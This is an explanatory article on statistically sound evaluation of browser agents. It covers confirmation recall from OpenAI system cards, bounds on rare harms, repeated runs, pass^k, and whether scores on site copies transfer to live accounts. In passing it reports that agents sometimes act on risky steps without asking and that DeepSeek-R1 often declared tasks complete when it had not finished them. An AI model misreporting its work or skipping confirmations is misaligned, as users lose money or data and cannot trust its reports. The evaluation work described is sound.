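OpenAI reports confirmation tests in several of its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. The tests measure recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation where the agent asked for it. The missed-pause rate is one minus recall.

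The first results were for Operator, a browser agent based on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average. In one example, the user told it to delete every email under one label, and it selected the emails but asked before deleting them. Under OpenAI's policy, as in the scheme for Fara-1.5, the user's request doesn't count as approval of the last step.

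OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May for a version of Operator based on its o3 model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the July results for ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools. The most recent results here come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April.

| Agent or model | Date | All or general confirmations | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
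|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Differences of a few points between these rows mean little. OpenAI's July card lists 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, but their own cards list 92% and 94%, so the test or its grading had probably changed. OpenAI also warns that 91.0% is too low, because many of the apparent failures were grading errors. The general figure has stayed between 91% and 94%, and grading errors may explain part of the shortfall from 100%.

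Financial transactions look much better, at 100% since May 2025. That is reassuring about the cases OpenAI thought to include, but the cards don't give the number of financial tasks. For high-stakes messages, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, but without the number of tests we can't tell whether the drop is more than chance.

None of these results includes how often the agent pauses needlessly, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. The May card reports that over-refusals fell from 30% to 13%, but these are refusals of acceptable tasks rather than needless questions about tasks the agent accepted.

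GPT-5.5 can follow a confirmation policy set by an app's developer alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. OpenAI supplies the policy in the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. An evaluator should publish this message with the results, because the same model may ask for confirmation at different points under another policy. The evaluator can also change the policy, keep the tasks the same and see whether the pauses change as intended.

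### Tests of harmful mistakes

Confirmation tests don't show how often an agent would do harm if it didn't ask first. To estimate this, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

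OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure. If users noticed every mistake when the agent asked, the reduction would equal the 92% recall, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. If they noticed only three in four, the reduction would be 69%. A simulated user who approves everything would prevent no harm. The evaluator should therefore plant some mistakes, such as a wrong date on the gym's form, and check whether the agent's question gives a person enough information to notice them.

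OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 avoids destroying data by accident. It scored 0.90, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.4. In a harder test, agents had to undo their own changes after a long run while leaving a simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4, and undid its own changes perfectly in 52%, compared with 18%. These tests concern work on files, but the design would also suit logged-in accounts. For example, an agent could create several draft emails while a simulated user adds another, and then have to delete only its own.

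### Harms too rare to see

If an agent causes no harm in a test, the true rate of harm may still be too high. Suppose the agent has the same probability p of causing harm in every run, independently of the others. The probability of n harmless runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ClawBench has 153 tasks. If an agent runs each task once and all 153 runs are harmless, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful runs is 1.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, 153 harmless runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of runs.

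| Harmless runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 153 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 2% is high for an agent that works every day, because someone who gave it ten tasks a week would see about ten harmful actions a year. Small manual tests can't rule out high failure rates. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. If those tasks were a random sample of such situations, a failure rate of 31% would still be compatible with the result.

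Counting runs can also overstate the evidence. If an agent reaches the last step in only 30 of 153 runs, it had only 30 opportunities to take an unauthorised final action. The bound is then 9.5% per opportunity, although it is still 1.9% per run. If the grader also detects only half of the harmful actions, the bound per run rises from 1.9% to about 3.9%.

An evaluator can find rare harms in fewer runs by making them easier to commit. For example, the gym's locker box could already be ticked, or the address book could contain two people with the same name. The harm rate measured this way applies only to situations with such traps, so the evaluator also needs a random sample of ordinary tasks to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

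Safeguards make the remaining harms harder to measure. If confirmations cut Operator's five serious mistakes per 100 prompts by 90%, about one per 200 prompts would remain. A repeat of the 100-prompt test would then show no serious mistakes about 61% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that the true rate was below one in 200.

### Weighting harms by severity

Counting every harm equally treats a typing error in an email like a payment to the wrong person. The usual remedy is to give each harm a weight and add up the weights, but the weights can decide which agent looks safer. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks:

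| | Minor mistakes | Serious mistakes | Total if a serious mistake counts as 5 minor ones | Total if it counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 21 |

Agent B looks safer with a weight of 5, but agent A looks safer with a weight of 20. The ranking changes at a weight of 9, and the test doesn't show whether the right weight is above or below that. The evaluator should report how many minor and serious mistakes each agent made and the weight at which the ranking changes, so that readers can judge for themselves.

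Even the classification of mistakes can be arbitrary. The category containing Operator's five more serious mistakes combines how hard a mistake is to reverse with how much it matters. Removing email labels in bulk may be impossible to undo but only tedious for the owner. A wrong food item is usually trivial, unless the person is allergic to it. The wrong date on a medication reminder could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the medicine.

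Some of these weights are easier to set for a particular account. Before the first run, the evaluator can ask the gym member to put a value in money or time on losing the locker, paying for an extra month and answering one unnecessary question from the agent. The answers serve as weights for that member, but another member with nothing in the locker might give very different ones.

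## Repeating runs and comparing agents

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first and 0.70 on its third. An evaluator who ran each model once could have ranked either one higher.

### Four sources of variation

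Some of the variation comes from the model, which picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small numerical differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

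The site also varies between runs. A pop-up that takes a tenth of a second longer to load can change an entire run, according to Yue's *How we built scalable evaluation infrastructure for AI web agents*, which describes practice at the company Browser Use. Sites also run A/B tests, in which different visitors get different versions of a page. Even changes that don't affect the task can affect an agent's results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic changes to a desktop computer between runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed three times out of three fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's share fell from 45% to 42%, which could be chance.

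The other two sources are the account's history and the judge. A model judge may give different verdicts on the same run, which an evaluator can measure by grading a saved trajectory several times. Repeated runs and judgements make up for a judge's random mistakes. Yue argues that they are enough because the judge's mistakes don't favour either verdict, but a judge that always overlooks the ticked locker box on the gym's page will overlook it in every run.

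| Source | Synthetic, comparable or cloned site | Recorded pages | Live site with the last step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sampling | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The site's content and timing | Gone if the evaluator fixes the data, clock and delays | Content is fixed; timing may vary | Remains |
| The account's history | Gone after a full reset | Fixed at the time of recording | Partly remains: carts, drafts and viewed items persist |
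| The judge | Gone with a state check | Gone with a scripted check | Remains, unless code can grade the blocked request |

Inconsistent results across runs can come from a vague task rather than from randomness in the agent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Before attributing inconsistent results to the model, the evaluator should check whether the agent interpreted the task in a different but reasonable way each time.

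Inconsistent results also tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports running one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The variation in its overall score came mostly from whether it finished the work and less from the judge. After a few runs of every task, an evaluator can use the remaining budget for more runs of the tasks with mixed results, as long as every task keeps the same weight in the final score.

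### Carry-over between runs

Carry-over is any effect of one run on a later one. The gym membership is an extreme case, because an agent can cancel it only once per account. In a shop, an order changes the recommendations that the next agent sees. It may also leave a saved address, which makes the next order easier. Carry-over can therefore help or hurt the agent that runs second.

Separate accounts don't prevent all carry-over. One agent may book the last place in a class, or trigger stricter checks for everyone on the same network. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) require that no two attempts in their test of business tasks share database records, cached data or side effects. An evaluator who controls the server can meet this rule with a reset.

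On a live site, the best substitute is a pool of identically seeded accounts, each with the same plan, start date and history. The evaluator uses each account once and assigns accounts to agents at random, because the site may treat some accounts differently in undisclosed ways. If the evaluator can undo a task, such as adding an item to a cart, both agents can use the same account. The evaluator should run one agent first on half the accounts and the other agent first on the rest.

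The agents should also run close together in time. *RMSWeb* (2026) runs all the agents it compares on live sites within the same window, because scores drift as sites change. The evaluator can rerun a known agent at intervals to detect drift. If its score falls by more than its usual variation, the site or the grading has probably changed. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computer is the best choice for this agent, because no developer can update it during the test.

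### Forty accounts and two agents

Suppose the gym agrees to a test of agents A and B with 40 new memberships, each with a locker. The evaluator could run it like this:

1. Open all the accounts in the same week, on the same plan, and check that their pages match.
2. Put the accounts into 20 pairs, and toss a coin to decide which account in each pair goes to agent A.
3. Run five pairs a day for four days. Start both runs in a pair within a few minutes of each other, and toss another coin to decide which agent goes first.
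4. Each morning and evening, run a known agent on a separate account with the final request blocked, so that its membership stays active.
5. Retire each account after its run, even if the run failed, because the agent may have changed something.

Here is one possible result:

| | B succeeded | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 11 pairs | 6 pairs |
| A failed | 1 pair | 2 pairs |

Agent A succeeded on 17 of its 20 accounts (85%) and agent B on 12 (60%), a lead of 25 points for A. Only the seven pairs with different outcomes help to separate the agents, and A did better in six of them. If the agents were equally good, seven such pairs would split at least as unevenly as six to one about 12.5% of the time, so the result favours A but is not conclusive.

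The evaluator would need about 46 accounts per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 85% and 60%, assuming the usual 5% threshold and independent runs. Telling 85% from 75% would take about 250 accounts per agent, which would cost roughly $20,000 for two agents at $40 for each membership and locker. Live accounts are therefore practical for finding large differences, but finding small ones requires a clone that is cheap to reset.

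All 40 runs also use the same task, so the result covers only cancelling at this gym. Agent B might still be better at booking classes.

### What one run per task can support

Most benchmarks do the opposite and run many tasks once each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 51 of ClawBench's 153 tasks, or 33.3%. If p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks, the approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

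The margin for this result is 7.5 points, so the interval runs from about 26% to 41%. The calculation treats the 153 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. It doesn't account for a biased judge or for changes in the site's behavior from one week to the next.

Qwen 3.5 passed 40 tasks (26.1%), so Claude's lead is 7.2 points. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.2 points. Dividing the lead by this error gives z = 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The data are compatible with a range from a three-point lead for Qwen to a 17-point lead for Claude.

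More runs of the same tasks would help, but how much depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose an agent always passes 31 of the 153 tasks, passes another 40 half the time and never passes the rest. Its average score is again 33.3%, with these margins:

| Runs per task | Margin for similar tasks in general | Margin for these 153 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 6.5 points | 1.8 points |
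| 20 | 6.3 points | 0.9 points |

Repeating runs soon gives a precise score on the chosen tasks, but it doesn't measure how the agent would do on other tasks. Spending the money on new tasks is a better way to find that out.

Detecting a small improvement takes many runs, even on a fixed set of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each task, and detecting a one-point gain takes four times as many, about 36.

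### Comparing agents task by task

The calculation for Claude and Qwen wastes information, because both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are impossible for both, and neither kind helps to rank them. A paired test looks only at the tasks where the results differ. If b is the number of tasks that only Claude passed and c is the number that only Qwen passed, McNemar's test gives:

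z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

We know from the totals that b − c is 11. We don't know b + c, because it depends on how many tasks both models passed. The table gives three possibilities.

| Both passed | Only Claude passed | Only Qwen passed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 38 | 27 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 26 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 35 | 16 | 5 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the models overlap about as much as they would by chance, so pairing makes no difference. In the last row, the same 7.2-point lead is fairly strong evidence that Claude is better on tasks like these.

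The test needs each agent's result on every task, not just a published average, and the agents must have attempted the same version of each task. Zhang and colleagues have released their agents' trajectories, so a reader could work out which row is closest to the truth. The reader should also decide in advance which models to compare. Eight models make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, we would expect one or two pairs to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

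With several runs per task, an evaluator can compare the number of successes on each task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference. They also apply McNemar's test to whether an agent passed a task on every run, which can reveal that a change made an agent less dependable on some tasks even though its average rose.

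### Success once and success every time

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated tries. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If every try has the same probability p of success, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, five tries give a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

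Pass^k is a better measure than pass@k for agents working in accounts. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program, but in an account every attempt takes effect. If an agent wrongly ends the locker rental on its first attempt, a correct second attempt doesn't restore it. A person who gives an agent the same job every month also needs it to succeed every month, and the 90% agent has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

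An evaluator can't calculate either measure from an average score. Suppose one agent passes each task 90% of the time, while another always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 90%, but pass^5 is 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second is easier to use because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

The evaluator should instead run each task n times, count the c successes, and average this estimate over all tasks:

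pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. If an agent passes a task in seven of ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 35/120, or 29%.

Published results show how far apart the measures can be:

| Agent | Kind of task | k | One try | At least one success in k | Success in all k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | Programming | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
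| DeepSWE-preview | Programming | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Desktop computer | 10 | – | 78% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business records | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business records | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

The programming results come from Bjarnason and colleagues, the desktop result from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and the business results from Li and colleagues. The business tasks are the closest to work inside accounts, since agents change bookings, process refunds and update insurance claims, and a state check tests for unwanted changes. But these agents call software tools directly instead of using a browser, so the figures may not hold for browser agents.

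If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing every business task, it would pass all 20 tries on only 0.03% of them. It actually does so on 47.5%, which means it is dependable on those tasks and weak or erratic on the rest. Qwen's average is only 15 points lower, but Qwen is dependable on far fewer tasks.

### When tasks expire

Live tasks also stop working, which complicates comparisons over several months. *WebHarbor* lists 22% of WebVoyager tasks as outdated, and Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier project, WebCanvas, in which 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year.

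Teams deal with expired tasks in different ways. Of WebVoyager's original 643 tasks, *RMSWeb* keeps 588 and *Back to Basics* (2026) keeps 536. These choices can change an agent's score a lot. An agent that passes 500 of the 643 tasks scores 78%. If all 107 tasks that *Back to Basics* removes were ones the agent failed, its score would rise to 93%.

*Back to Basics* allows a task to be removed because of its wording or its website, but never because of whether an agent solved it. This rule guards against choosing tasks to suit an agent. The paper also warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the full set of tasks.

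Changing the dates in a task can also change its difficulty. Akkil and colleagues point out that an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so a date eight months away takes more steps than one three weeks away. Their revised tasks avoid this by using relative dates.

Checking hundreds of tasks by hand is slow. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes a partly automatic method. It first replays recorded solutions on the live site. If fewer than three replays work, a capable model is told the correct target and attempts the task, to see whether the task is still possible. If the model fails, the maintainers try to keep the request and replace only the target, for example with a newer product that suits the same user.

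A replacement task may be easier or harder than the original, so the evaluator should run the known agent on both while the original still works. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a sensible policy in which maintainers check tasks regularly, replace broken ones with tasks of similar complexity, and archive every old version of the benchmark. Evaluators can still compare agents tested on different versions by using the tasks that didn't change.

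### Reruns after blocking

For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues updated the time-sensitive tasks in each benchmark, including 270 in WebTailBench. They ran their models three times and reported the average. Each run had two passes. In the first, the agents used browsers hosted by the company Browserbase. In the second, the researchers reran only the tasks that had failed because a site blocked the agent, without using Browserbase.

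The protocol builds on the one in *Fara-7B* (2025), which allows up to five retries when a connection drops or a page fails to load. A run that finishes with a wrong result isn't retried, and a task that still can't run after the retries counts as a failure.

Reruns reduce the effect of outages and blocks, but like reviewing only the failures, they can only raise a score. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks, and the harness wrongly labels a fifth of its real failures, or 8% of all tasks, as blocked. If the agent passes 60% of those on the rerun, its score rises to 64.8% even though the agent has not improved.

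The labels can be hard to assign correctly because an agent may cause the block itself, for example by reloading a page every second. If those runs are repeated, an agent that is often blocked gets more second chances than a careful one. The evaluator should write the rule for reruns before the test, apply it without knowing which agent produced the run, and publish the scores from before and after reruns. In a paired comparison, rerunning both agents whenever either one is blocked is fairer.

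The *Fara-7B* protocol uses a fresh browser for each retry, but this doesn't undo changes the agent has made inside an account. If an agent accepts a discount offer and the gym's site then blocks it, the rerun also needs a new account from the pool.

Other teams may have produced their scores under different rules. Awadallah and colleagues list 72.3% for their largest model on Online-Mind2Web and 58.3% for OpenAI's Operator, but they took Operator's score from a leaderboard. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, though changes to the sites or different handling of blocked runs could explain some of it.

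### Head-to-head votes

Some tasks have no clear pass or fail. If a user asks for a good weekend trip, two agents may return different but reasonable plans. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had people submit their own tasks, gave each task to two randomly chosen models, and asked the person who submitted it which had done better. That person could read each agent's answer and watch an animation of its steps.

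The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength βᵢ. The probability that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If agent i's strength is 0.5 higher than agent j's, i should win about 62% of their contests. The model can also rank two agents that never competed against each other, as long as they faced some of the same opponents.

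The ranking of five models is based on 109 votes, or about 11 per pair, so the order is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 came first even though it was the only model that couldn't see screenshots. In a separate test on the BBC's website, R1 never noticed the privacy banner covering part of the page, yet it declared tasks complete more often than any other model. Some voters may have rewarded a confident answer.

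People often disagreed about ties. When new voters judged 25 of the contests, their majority choice matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, but every time once the researchers excluded ties. As judges, GPT-4o matched the original votes 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%.

Votes also don't measure an agent's absolute level of success. Anupam and colleagues ignored votes that both agents were bad because they wanted to measure partial progress, so an agent could win without completing the task. That would be a serious fault in a test on accounts, where the better of two agents might still have ended the locker rental. Voters also can't see what changed on the server. For the gym task, an evaluator should grade the cancellation with a state check and use votes only for qualities with no right answer, such as how clearly each agent explained the final charge.

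## Checking whether scores carry over to real accounts

An agent that passes 90% of its tasks on a clone of the gym's site may not do as well in a member's real account. To find out, the evaluator has to compare results from both. Few such comparisons exist, and most of their tasks are look-ups, because live benchmarks largely leave out purchases, deletions and cancellations.

### Three claims that need different evidence

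Someone who says a test carries over to live sites may mean that agents' scores match, that their rankings match, or that training on copies of those sites helps an agent on the live ones.

| Claim | What it is useful for | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores match | Predicting how often an agent will succeed | The same agents and tasks in both places, with a small difference for every agent |
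| Rankings match | Choosing between agents | Several agents in both places, with gaps too large to be chance |
| Training on copies helps | Deciding how to train an agent | Two models that differ only in whether they trained on the copies, both tested live |

If every score on a clone matched the score on real accounts, the rankings would match too. Otherwise, one claim can be true without the others. A clone that adds 15 points to every agent's score ranks the agents correctly but overestimates their success on real accounts. An agent might also learn from a clone where the gym keeps its cancellation page, even if scores on the clone don't predict scores on real accounts.

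### Rankings on live sites and copies

*WebHarbor* provides the most direct comparison of rankings by reporting scores for four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on copies of the same sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

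The four agents ranked in the same order live as on the copies. A random order would match the live one 1 time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not strong, especially as the top three agents are within four points of each other on the copies. The tasks were also mostly look-ups, so the match is little evidence that the order would hold for purchases or deletions.

The scores don't carry over nearly as well. Agents score about 11 points higher on the copies on average, but subtracting 11 points from every score would overestimate GPT-5.1's live score by about eight points and underestimate Orchard-4B's by about seven. Orchard-4B's lead over GPT-5.1 also shrinks from 18 points on the live sites to four on the copies. WebHarbor attributes the higher scores to fewer outdated tasks and access restrictions. If so, GPT-5.1 may have met more of these obstacles on the live sites than the other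 agents did, but the published figures don't show how much of each agent's rise came from avoiding them.

Another set of results in the same paper, covering four versions of one small Qwen model, contains a reversal. OpenWebRL-4B-SFT was trained on recorded examples. OpenWebRL-4B and WebHarbor-4B both started from that version and were trained further by trial and error, OpenWebRL-4B on live sites and WebHarbor-4B on copies.

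| Agent | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebHarbor's test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 60.2% | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 67.0% | 19.7% |
| WebHarbor-4B | 81.2% | 70.4% | 30.0% |

Practice on live sites raised OpenWebRL-4B's live scores by 14 and 20 points but lowered its score on the copies by more than nine. With 306 test tasks, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that WebHarbor's test set includes logins and saved changes, which an agent practising on live sites would rarely meet. OpenWebRL-4B also scored lower than its parent on WebArena (20.4% against 26.1%), where many tasks change records.

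If that explanation is right, the copies may predict performance on account tasks better than the live benchmarks do. Nobody has run these four agents on real accounts, so this is untested.

### WebForge's argument that its scores transfer

Yuan and colleagues argue that results on WebForge's generated sites should transfer because the sites use real data and designs, include pop-ups and delays, and run in an ordinary browser. They acknowledge that they ran no formal correlation study and instead point to broad agreement between their ranking and those of other benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, from the company Browser Use, has 100 hard live-web tasks, and they say it ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and GPT-5 third.

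This is weak evidence even if the order is right. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and WebForge tested GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. The order is also hard to check now, because the results *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) lists for these tasks are for newer versions of Gemini and Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are practically tied, at 59.3% and 59.0%.

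GPT-5 mini is the only model in both sets of results, and its scores don't fit the argument well. On the live tasks, it scored 37.0%, 15 points below GPT-5's 52.4%. On WebForge, it scored 60.4%, slightly above GPT-5.2's 59.5%. GPT-5.2 succeeded GPT-5, so one would expect it to keep most of that lead. WebForge may not measure something that separates the larger models from the smaller one on live sites, or the two harnesses may suit the models differently.

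Yuan and colleagues also found that removing screenshots lowered two Gemini models' scores by about 16 points each, and they note a similar effect in VisualWebArena's results. But VisualWebArena also uses self-hosted sites, so both results come from controlled tests.

### Training on copies

The case that training on replicas carries over to live sites is stronger. Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of four sites that WebVoyager covers, recorded successful runs on them, and trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on those runs. They then tested it on the live sites against a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, enough to learn to use the harness.

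| Live site | Without replica training | With replica training |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model improved on every site, even though the replicas differed from the originals in layout, advertising and loading times. If the replicas had put menus in the wrong places or made buttons do the wrong things, practice on them would probably have helped less or even done harm. The improvement is therefore evidence that the replicas are realistic.

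Part of the gain may come simply from the improved model having had more training data. A fairer comparison would give the other model the same number of runs on replicas of unrelated sites. Any remaining difference would come from learning about these four specific sites.

Even if it were run perfectly, this experiment would not show that replica scores predict live scores, because Awadallah and colleagues don't report how the two models scored on the four replicas. A model could score 60% or 95% on the replicas and still gain ten points on the live sites.

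WebHarbor-4B's results support the same conclusion about training. It was not trained on any of WebVoyager's 15 sites, yet it scored 21 points higher on them than its parent model and seven points higher than the version trained on live sites. The WebHarbor paper takes the other models' scores from an earlier publication, so differences in when the tests were run and in the state of the sites may account for some of the lead.

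Awadallah and colleagues' other results show that a live look-up score is a poor guide to performance on account tasks. Fara-7B completed 73.5% of WebVoyager's live look-up tasks but only 18.8% of the tasks on their six replicas of email, calendar and similar applications. Its successor, Fara-1.5-9B, completed 86.6% and 71.8%. The gap between the two models was 13 points on the look-ups and 53 on the account tasks, largely because only the newer one had trained on those applications.

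### Scores on synthetic and recorded pages

WARC-Bench allows a comparison between invented pages and recordings of real ones, though it doesn't include live sites. Srivastava and colleagues used a development set with 178 synthetic tasks and 60 tasks on recorded real pages. They trained the models marked "WARC" first on examples from stronger models, then trained two of them further through practice on synthetic tasks.

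| Model | Synthetic pages | Recorded real pages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC 72B, examples and practice | 87.6% | 76.7% | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.0% | 78.9% | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's harness | 79.9% | 76.1% | −3.8 |
| WARC 72B, examples only | 78.2% | 68.9% | −9.3 |
| WARC 7B, examples and practice | 78.1% | 54.4% | −23.7 |
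| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 61.7% | −11.0 |
| WARC 7B, examples only | 70.6% | 54.5% | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 64.2% | 51.7% | −12.6 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 62.2% | 49.4% | −12.7 |
| OpenCUA 32B | 51.1% | 41.7% | −9.5 |
| OpenCUA 7B | 48.0% | 41.7% | −6.4 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 44.0% | 26.6% | −17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.9% | 11.7% | −5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 14.5% | +6.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 scored three to 24 points lower on the real pages. GPT-4o was the exception, but it failed nearly every task. Its scores correspond to completing about 14 synthetic tasks and nine real ones, so a few easy tasks among the 60 could explain the difference.

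The synthetic and real pages have different tasks, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than the pages themselves. But harder tasks can't easily explain why the drop varies so much between models. Practising on synthetic tasks raised the smaller WARC model's score by 7.5 points on synthetic pages but didn't raise it on real ones. The model overtook GPT-5 on the synthetic pages but stayed seven points behind on the recordings. The larger model gained 9.4 points on synthetic pages and 7.8 on real ones, so practice on synthetic pages can carry over, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it has.

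An evaluator should ask whether an agent's developer trained it on the test sites or on similarly made sites. If so, its test score will probably overstate its ability relative to agents without that training.

### What a near-perfect score can tell

The strongest agents are close to the maximum score on WebHarbor's test. With a harness that only lets the agent operate the browser, GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the 306 tasks according to the coded checks and 95.4% according to a model judge. The paper's text gives both scores as above 95%, which doesn't match its results table. The coded checks counted about 41 failures and the judge about 14. A person would need to review the roughly 30 runs on which they disagreed to determine how close the agent is to a perfect score.

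An evaluator would need about 1,500 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of telling an agent that scores 95% from one that scores 97%.

The test is still an easy way to screen out weak agents, because an agent that fails basic tasks on a good clone isn't ready for a real account. It can also catch a bad update. If an agent that normally passes 95% of the 306 tasks falls to 88% after a change to its harness, the drop is too large to be chance.

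The few remaining failures are worth reading one by one. Two agents may both pass 95% of tasks, but one may fail the rest by running out of time and the other by cancelling the wrong order.

Near-perfect scores on copies don't mean that live sites are nearly solved. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 77.9 out of 100 on 180 tasks on live websites. That figure averages partial marks on different tasks in a different harness, so the gap between it and 95.4 doesn't measure the effect of moving from copies to live sites.

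### Faults, redesigns and logins

Copies usually load quickly, never break and always look the same. One way to measure how much this raises an agent's score is to add slow loading, errors and changes in appearance to a copy, then compare the scores.

WAREX, a tool by Kara and colleagues, sits between the agent's browser and the site and replaces some of the site's responses. To simulate a network error, it waits ten seconds and shows an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the code 500. The researchers tested both faults on three benchmarks with agents based on GPT-4o, then repeated the runs with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

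| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agents often gave up, and their average run fell from 12.6 steps to about three. Telling the agents to refresh restored nearly all of the lost success on WebVoyager and some of it on WebArena, but it didn't help with network errors on REAL. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may well refresh without being told, so the method is more useful today than the numbers.

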